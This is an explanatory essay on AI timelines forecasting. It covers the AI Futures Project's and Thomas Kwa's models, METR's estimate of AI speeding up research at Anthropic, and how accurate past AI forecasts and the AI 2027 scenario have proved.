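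The second stage ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher and depends on "research taste", the skill of choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. Faster coding helps less and less at this stage because the project runs short of chips for experiments. In the third stage, AI improves itself without human researchers. With Eli Lifland's parameters, better taste alone usually isn't enough to keep that process accelerating. In the median case, each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the one before, but in 38% of simulations the doublings get faster.

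With Lifland's parameters, the model gave late 2030 as the median date for the Automated Coder. He moved his own forecast to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and possible data shortages. His range ran from a 10% chance by mid-2027 to a 90% chance by 2085. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the project's leaders, kept his model's median but widened the range in both directions. In *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, the Japanese technology journalist 一色 (2026) gives the model's representative dates as May 2031 for the Automated Coder and July 2034 for superintelligence.

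These dates were several years later than those from the model behind the *AI 2027* scenario, which the project had published that April. The project compared typical runs of the two models and put the difference at about five years. Two of those years came from a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. The old model had wrongly assumed that improvements don't get harder to find, and it contained a bug. Counting experiment compute, expecting slower growth in chips and staff, and changing other parameters each added about a year. Corrections to the model had therefore changed the forecast more than new evidence about AI had.

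The forecast date is most sensitive to assumptions about how the time horizon grows. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing only the parameter for whether doublings get easier can move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. When Kokotajlo switched to steady doublings, his date moved five years later, to 2034. When he also used the faster doubling time seen since 2024, it moved earlier, to 2030.

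Past data don't show which assumption is right. Epoch AI fitted several curves to AI test results and checked how well each predicted results left out of the fit. For METR's time horizon and two other measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, with the time horizon on a logarithmic scale. This looks more like a single change of pace than a continuous acceleration, but the pace could change again.

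### Kwa's eight parameters

Thomas Kwa of METR found the AI Futures Model's 33 parameters hard to understand and thought time horizons too vague a foundation. In February 2026 he published a version with eight parameters and no time horizons. It has two equations. The first gives the share of AI research tasks that AI can do:

f = 1 ÷ (1 + (E/(C × S))^v)

C is compute, S is the efficiency of software, and C × S is effective compute. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks. The number v determines how quickly automation rises after that. The second equation gives the speed at which software improves:

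speed = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

L is the number of human researchers. As AI takes over tasks, people concentrate on the rest, so each remaining task gets twice as many people at 50% automation and 100 times as many at 99%. α and ζ measure how much extra labour and compute help, and a higher β means that the difficulty of finding improvements rises faster.

Kwa made several assumptions that should delay the date. He assumed, for instance, that AI never does quite all of the research, and that extra work on automated tasks can't make up for a shortage of work on the others. Even so, his median date for 99% automation was in 2032. By 2035, most of his simulations had software at least 1,000 times as efficient as today's, and research output 300 to 3,000 times as high.

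The date depends mostly on v and β. A rough calculation shows the effect of v. It leaves out feedback, keeps effective compute growing 13-fold a year (Kwa's starting rate), and starts with AI doing 37.5% of tasks in January 2026 (the middle of Kwa's range).

| 1/v | Growth in effective compute needed for 99% automation | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (Kwa's lowest) | 2,000 times | Around the end of 2028 |
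| 2.85 (middle) | 2 million times | Autumn 2031 |
| 4.2 (Kwa's highest) | 2 billion times | Spring 2034 |

The middle row comes within about a year of Kwa's median, although it leaves out almost all the main features of his model. Automation speeds up research, while harder problems and slower growth in compute hold it back, and these effects roughly cancel over this period.

Kwa spent about 15 hours on the model and called the assumptions behind its parameters "basically educated guesses from other AI timelines models and asking around". He still concluded that any reasonable model would put the arrival of superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalled or people deliberately slowed it.

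### How the AI Futures Project's forecast moved in 2026

The AI Futures Project updated its forecasts on 2 April 2026, in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, and again in August. By then its members shared some of Kwa's doubts about time horizons. Nobody knew what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The August update therefore added two other ways to estimate the date, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers.

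The uplift method starts from the extra speed AI provides, which is the uplift minus one. Kokotajlo guessed that AI was making programmers twice as fast, that the extra speed doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The extra speed would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes just over four doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date in spring 2028. For revenue, the project noted that a leading company's sales had risen tenfold with every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. It then guessed how much a company would earn by the time it had an Automated Coder.

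The new methods moved the project's dates only slightly earlier. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave a Superhuman AI Researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

METR published its report on Anthropic less than three months later. METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had doubled but would have risen only 1.2-fold without AI, so AI had multiplied it by about 1.7 (2 ÷ 1.2). On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues used that figure to revise their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). All of them now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development. They gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

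They compared six methods:

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growing effect of each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
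| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| A simple model by Davidson, assuming that better software alone can sustain an intelligence explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Extending staff's own reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |

The full model gives the earliest date for two reasons. First, it includes the speed-up that comes as AI does more research, which most of the other methods leave out. Second, in most simulations that reach a 1.7-fold speed-up by November, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September. When Lifland and colleagues kept only simulations that also had a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the date moved later, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is fast but slower than in most simulations that reach 1.7.

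The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them rely on data from inside Anthropic or on METR's interpretation of it. METR would not have been surprised if overall progress had sped up by a factor of only 1.3. If AI caused 80% of that increase, AI alone would have sped up progress by a factor of about 1.2. Staff may also exaggerate how much AI helps them, which would inflate the estimate based on their reports.

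### Why the August model missed the speed-up

Even Kokotajlo's version of the August model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of at least 1.7 by November. Lifland and colleagues considered changes to the model's parameters and structure, but reached no firm conclusion about what had gone wrong.

Part of the explanation is that a 1.7-fold speedup in overall progress is very large. If labour has a weight of one third in research and algorithms supply between 45% and 58% of AI progress, as in the estimates discussed earlier, AI would have to make researchers 11 to 17 times as productive to achieve it. Kokotajlo's guesses in August implied that programmers would be only about 2.5 times as fast by November. The AI Futures Model uses different formulas, but it also limits the benefit of faster coding when chips are scarce.

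The December 2025 corrections probably contributed too, since the largest one reduced AI's estimated effect on research before full automation. Zvi also notes that forecasters had expected the trends to slow down, if anything. Kokotajlo thought in December that companies would soon be unable to keep expanding reinforcement learning so quickly.

The simulations that did match METR's estimate suggest another possibility, that AI had become better at choosing experiments than the project assumed. Or METR's estimate may be too high, in which case the August model was less wrong than it seems.

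The February 2027 date comes from keeping only the simulations that match an observation. This works well if the model is sound and something unlikely happened. But the model gave the observation less than a 4% chance, so the model itself may be faulty. If so, the few simulations that match may do so for the wrong reasons, and their later predictions deserve little trust. The straight-line methods avoid this problem, but they leave out further acceleration.

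### Do complex models add anything?

*A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, a physicist's essay, argues that forecasts from the AI Futures Project's earlier model have little support. The physicist thought people should act on a model's predictions only if it had a strong theoretical justification or a record of matching existing data, and that this one had neither. The physicist declined to offer an alternative, arguing that a precise forecast would only make people overconfident, and recommended plans that work under extreme uncertainty. The project replied that it had never asked anyone to trust the model completely and that its members also used other evidence.

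A related criticism, supported by a good deal of evidence, is that the results mostly restate the judgements people put in. The project says that only some of its parameters come from data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. In August, Kokotajlo was struck that time horizons, coding uplift and revenue all gave him nearly the same date, but he had chosen the parameters for all three. The project acknowledged that its members might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters. In December, Lifland added a year and a half by hand, an adjustment as large as many of the effects the model calculates.

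Simple extrapolation needs judgement as well. In late 2025 the leading AI company had revenue of about $20 billion a year, growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, most of the world economy, around the end of 2031. To get an AGI date from this trend, a forecaster must assume that AI revenue won't level off, although revenue did in every earlier fast-growing technology industry, and decide how much revenue would indicate AGI.

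Writing the judgements down makes mistakes easier to find. The project's *AI 2027* model assumed that research never gets harder, and the project discovered this only because the assumption was in the equations, where people could check it. A model can also show which disagreements matter. In Kwa's model, the relative importance of labour and compute hardly changes the date, because both are growing so quickly. Forecasters would therefore learn more by studying v and β. Unlike an informal opinion, the August model gave a precise probability for something that METR could estimate three months later.

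Still, the modellers and a few interested critics have done most of the checking. Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent institutions test these models as thoroughly as others test climate and economic models, and systematically compare the models' predictions with what happens.

For dates in the next year or two, extrapolating a direct measure of AI's effect on research is probably more reliable than using a model with 33 parameters. Extrapolation can't show what happens once AI does all the research, because that has never happened, so forecasts of takeoff need a model with feedback. Both approaches would benefit most from repeated measurements. In December 2025 Kokotajlo wanted a good study of coding uplift every six months, which would show how fast the effect was growing. METR has estimated AI's contribution at only one point in time, so forecasters have had to infer its growth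 from Anthropic's internal data and staff surveys.

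## How accurate have past forecasts been?

The AI Futures Project's August model, one of the most detailed forecasting models, underestimated the speed-up that METR reported three months later, giving it less than a 4% chance. For most of the history of AI, the famous forecasts were wrong in the other direction, predicting human-level machines decades too early.

### Forecasts that came too early

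In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within 20 years. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) describes repeated cycles since the 1950s in which confident predictions and heavy investment gave way to disappointment and funding cuts. Mitchell partly blames researchers' limited understanding of intelligence, which makes it hard to judge how far away a goal is. The paper lists conversational companions among the technologies that had proved much harder to build than people expected, though ChatGPT came out the following year.

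Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, analysed 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. Experts and non-experts alike most often predicted that it was 15 to 25 years away. The experts' predictions couldn't be distinguished from the non-experts', or from older predictions that had already failed. AI researchers' most recent forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), 18 years after the survey, falls in the same range, but the forecast date is getting closer instead of receding as time passes.

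The early record may also look worse than it was, because optimists were more likely to publish predictions. When Donald Michie surveyed computer scientists in the 1970s, most thought human-level AI would arrive after 2014.

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examined five well-known cases. The scientists who planned the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI research began, would have seemed the most reliable forecasters of their time, but they were wildly wrong. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider whom many AI researchers disliked, was largely right about the field's difficulties. Volunteers who checked the inventor Ray Kurzweil's predictions found them surprisingly accurate, but found his own grading of them very inaccurate.

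Some company leaders' predicted dates have passed too. In April 2024 Elon Musk said that AI smarter than the smartest human would probably arrive the next year, or within two years. Two years later, the best public model could reliably complete only software tasks that take a person up to about an hour and a half. According to Observer (2026), Dario Amodei predicted in January 2026 that AI would handle most software engineering from start to finish in six to 12 months, which means between July 2026 and January 2027.

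### Forecasts that came too late

Since 2022, forecasters have underestimated what AI would be able to do more often than they have overestimated it. In that year's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and experts made forecasts about three AI benchmarks and about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Across all four questions, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%.

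If the questions were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would put the chance of all four results at about 1 in 30,000. But all four resulted from the same improvement in language models, so this is closer to one large mistake than four. The superforecasters weren't pessimistic about technology in general, since they expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and the actual figure was 0.01 million.

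People who follow AI closely did better on benchmarks. Epoch AI scored the predictions that 421 people made for the end of 2025. Most were early in their careers, and half expected HLMI by 2030. Their median forecast was almost exactly right for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard maths problems with checkable answers. It was 20 percentage points too low for a set of hacking challenges and seven points too high for SWE-bench Verified. But even this group expected only about half the revenue that AI companies earned.

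In October 2026, Todd compared several groups' forecasts with the previous 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts had underestimated it somewhat less. When company leaders said something would happen in six months, a good guess was that it would take six to 18 months.

| What they forecast | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
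| FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | 421 survey respondents | 40% | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| SWE-bench Verified score, mid-2025 | *AI 2027* | 85% | 74.5% |
| Time horizon at 80% reliability, end of 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | 421 survey respondents | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
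| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | *AI 2027* | $38 billion | About $65 billion |

The Forecasting Research Institute's own results support the finding that forecasts underestimated the pace of progress. When its panel began forecasting time horizons on 20 April 2026, the longest time horizon at 80% reliability was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of three hours and six minutes for Claude Mythos, close to what the panel expected by the end of the year.

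The panel's results give less support to Todd's ranking. The median superforecaster predicted a 3.5-hour horizon, slightly longer than the median expert did, and expected eight-hour horizons two years sooner. Superforecasters were clearly behind the experts in 2022, but on this measure they no longer are.

Forecasters also disagreed a lot, so some were much less surprised than the median forecast suggests. Todd predicted 23% by the end of 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. That was well above the average forecast, but AI reached 53% a year early. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected at least 60% on the test's hard problems by 2030.

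Todd attributes the slow forecasts partly to doubt about whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. Another mistake was thinking in percentage points. Suppose a score rises from 2% to 4% in six months. Someone who expects two more points every six months predicts 10% two years after the score was 2%, but if the score keeps doubling it reaches 32% by then.

### The mathematics forecast

AI researchers' largest known forecasting error was about mathematics. In the December 2024 survey, their median forecast was that AI would solve a major open problem in about 2054, according to Todd. The survey's example was a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which a mathematics institute offered $1 million each in 2000. Levent Alpöge and Claude proved one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026, less than two years after the survey.

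Most other forecasters missed it too. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the institute's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. That is about 6% a year if the yearly chance is constant. Panellists who gave low odds argued that Olympiad problems can be solved in an afternoon with known techniques, while a Millennium problem can take a whole career. Todd gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027. When Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted rapid progress in mathematics in July 2025, Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

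In 2026, opinion still lagged behind AI's progress in mathematics. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* judged that AI was "nowhere near" solving major open problems. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* describes what followed. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture about distances between points. In July, an Anthropic mathematician reported that Claude had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra. OpenAI then announced solutions to ten more major problems.

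Whether a forecast has come true can depend on its wording. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) requires an AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. The median forecast of its 17 forecasters was December 2035. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis satisfies the panel's question but probably not the Metaculus one, because Alpöge guided Claude's approach.

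The researchers who forecast 2054 for mathematics forecast 2042 for HLMI. The two dates are strictly consistent, because HLMI only has to beat human workers, and no human had solved most of these problems. The error in the mathematics forecast is a reason to suspect that the HLMI date is also too late, but not by 28 years, since HLMI covers much work that is harder to check than a proof.

### How has *AI 2027* held up?

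In February 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the dated figures in its own *AI 2027* scenario with actual progress. It calculated the pace of progress on each figure relative to the scenario, where 100% means exactly on schedule, and put the overall pace at about 65%.

The individual results varied widely. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose 2.5 points by mid-2025, compared with 13 in the scenario. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion about four months late, while its revenue was slightly ahead of schedule. Seven of the 15 predictions were about compute, so the project averaged the results by category to stop compute from dominating. The plain average of all 15 is 75%, and the median is 84%.

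In August the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to 70–90% of the scenario's pace. Part of the rise may be due to the project dropping some older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. It calculated that the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace, or in early 2028 at 60%.

The scenario was wrong about several political and social developments. China has not merged its AI companies' work into one national project, and public concern about AI has barely changed in the survey its authors use to track it. They also expected the leading American company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but in February they estimated the lead at no more than two months.

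The forecasters predicted that AI would speed up AI research 1.9-fold by the end of 2026, and in August they thought actual progress was well behind that prediction. METR's November report implies that AI was speeding up AI progress at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.7. The two measures are not identical, but the prediction now looks much closer to correct.

Kurzweil's example is a reason for caution when forecasters grade themselves, but the project publishes its individual results, so others can check them. The review in Observer agreed that the scenario had been right about AI agents, which were struggling with consumers while improving rapidly at research and programming, but said it gave too little attention to the effects on entry-level jobs before the end of 2026.

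Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, which predicted AGI by 2027, has a similar record so far. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of its main predictions as on track, four as undecided and one as clearly wrong. The wrong one was that freely available models would fall far behind.

### A most likely date is not a median

Many readers took *AI 2027* to mean that its authors expected AGI by 2027. But 2027 was closer to their most likely year, or mode, than to their median. These made-up probabilities show how different the two can be:

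| Year AGI arrives | Chance | Total chance by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5% | 5% |
| 2027 | 18% | 23% |
| 2028 | 14% | 37% |
| 2029 | 10% | 47% |
| 2030 | 8% | 55% |
| After 2030 | 45% | 100% |

No single year is more likely than 2027, but the median is 2030, because that is when the total chance passes 50%. Someone with these beliefs would give a 77% chance that AGI won't have arrived by the end of 2027. When the scenario came out, Eli Lifland's median for AI that could take over all coding was 2030, about three years later than in the scenario.

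If 2027 passes without AGI, that will therefore be only weak evidence against the authors' views, so the scenario's final date is a poor test of their skill. The scenario's predictions for revenue and benchmarks are better tests because they can fail sooner and in more ways.

### Does a good record on benchmarks carry over to AGI?

Forecasters underestimated how fast AI's benchmark scores and revenue would rise, but most were right that AI would have little effect on GDP and total employment by now. The second forecast was easier because it amounted to expecting no change. The Forecasting Research Institute found that, on the 38 resolved questions from the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median forecast was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but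 still no better than extending the trend.

Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who observed that models get more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. The benchmark and GDP results fit this well, but revenue doesn't, because customers have spent more on AI than even enthusiasts expected.

These results don't show whose AGI forecasts are right, because nobody has scored an AGI forecast on an agreed definition. The answer to the tournament's question about 2030 depends on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom says that AGI exists, which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%. The institute's current panel will decide its own question by a vote. Some company leaders say AGI has already arrived, so a forecast of AGI by 2026 is correct by their standard, though not by most others.

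### Why calibration is difficult

A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. Checking this requires many forecasts with probabilities and known outcomes. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its predictions since 2018 and counts 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. This 48% success rate isn't enough to judge calibration, because it would be impressive if the predictions were unlikely but poor if they were nearly certain.

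Long-range forecasts are the hardest to check. Only 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes when the institute scored them, and the next group of outcomes is due in 2030. AGI forecasts are also hard to check because AGI will arrive at most once. If someone gives it a 10% chance of arriving by 2030 and it arrives in 2029, their forecast may have been badly wrong, or something unlikely may have happened.

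Forecasts of benchmark scores can be checked sooner, but scores soon approach the maximum. FrontierMath scores are already at 94%, so we can no longer learn much about a forecaster's skill from a forecast of 97% for 2030. A new benchmark can replace FrontierMath, but forecasters will have no past trend to extend.

Forecasts can also influence what they predict, which Sarma and colleagues list among the obstacles to validating them. A prediction that AGI is near may attract investment that brings it nearer, and a prediction of disaster may lead governments to prevent it. Harford (2026) points out in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that people often make forecasts to shape the future.

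Forecasters also influence one another. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) argues that the expert surveys in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* probably over-represented people who already believed in a coming "singularity". If so, the surveys made one community's shared belief look like independent scientific evidence.

The AI Futures Project now forecasts what would happen if developers moved as fast as technically possible. This separates technical questions from political ones, but if companies or governments slow development down, nobody will be able to score those forecasts directly.

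### How forecasters have changed their methods

Some forecasters now write down in advance what would change their minds. In spring 2026, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* listed measurements that would help show whether progress was speeding up. If Claude Mythos was as far ahead of the trend as Anthropic's index suggested, it should have had a time horizon of about six hours at 80% reliability. METR measured about half that, which counted against an acceleration. Todd also planned to check whether the next major models were above the trend, and METR later found that Anthropic's were.

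The AI Futures Project runs an annual public forecasting survey, with questions about benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up research. Its *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the project's members found it useful to register their 2025 forecasts in advance and then compare them with events. Todd now extends the faster trend on a logarithmic scale, and reports more accurate forecasts since making the change.

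AI can also make forecasts. The statistician Nate Silver expected it to take 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two, according to *How well can large language models predict the future?* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the institute announced that, on its test, AI had probably drawn level with skilled forecasters.

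*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in a separate contest, a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by 0.26 points per question, which was not statistically significant. In spring 2025 the gap was 20 points.

AI forecasters are cheap enough to answer thousands of questions, which should make short-range calibration much easier to study, but their AGI dates will be as hard to check as anyone else's. They also appear to be weaker at conditional questions, such as how a new law would change the chance of an accident. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the institute tested this about a year ago, AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The institute is preparing a new test, with results due in a few months.
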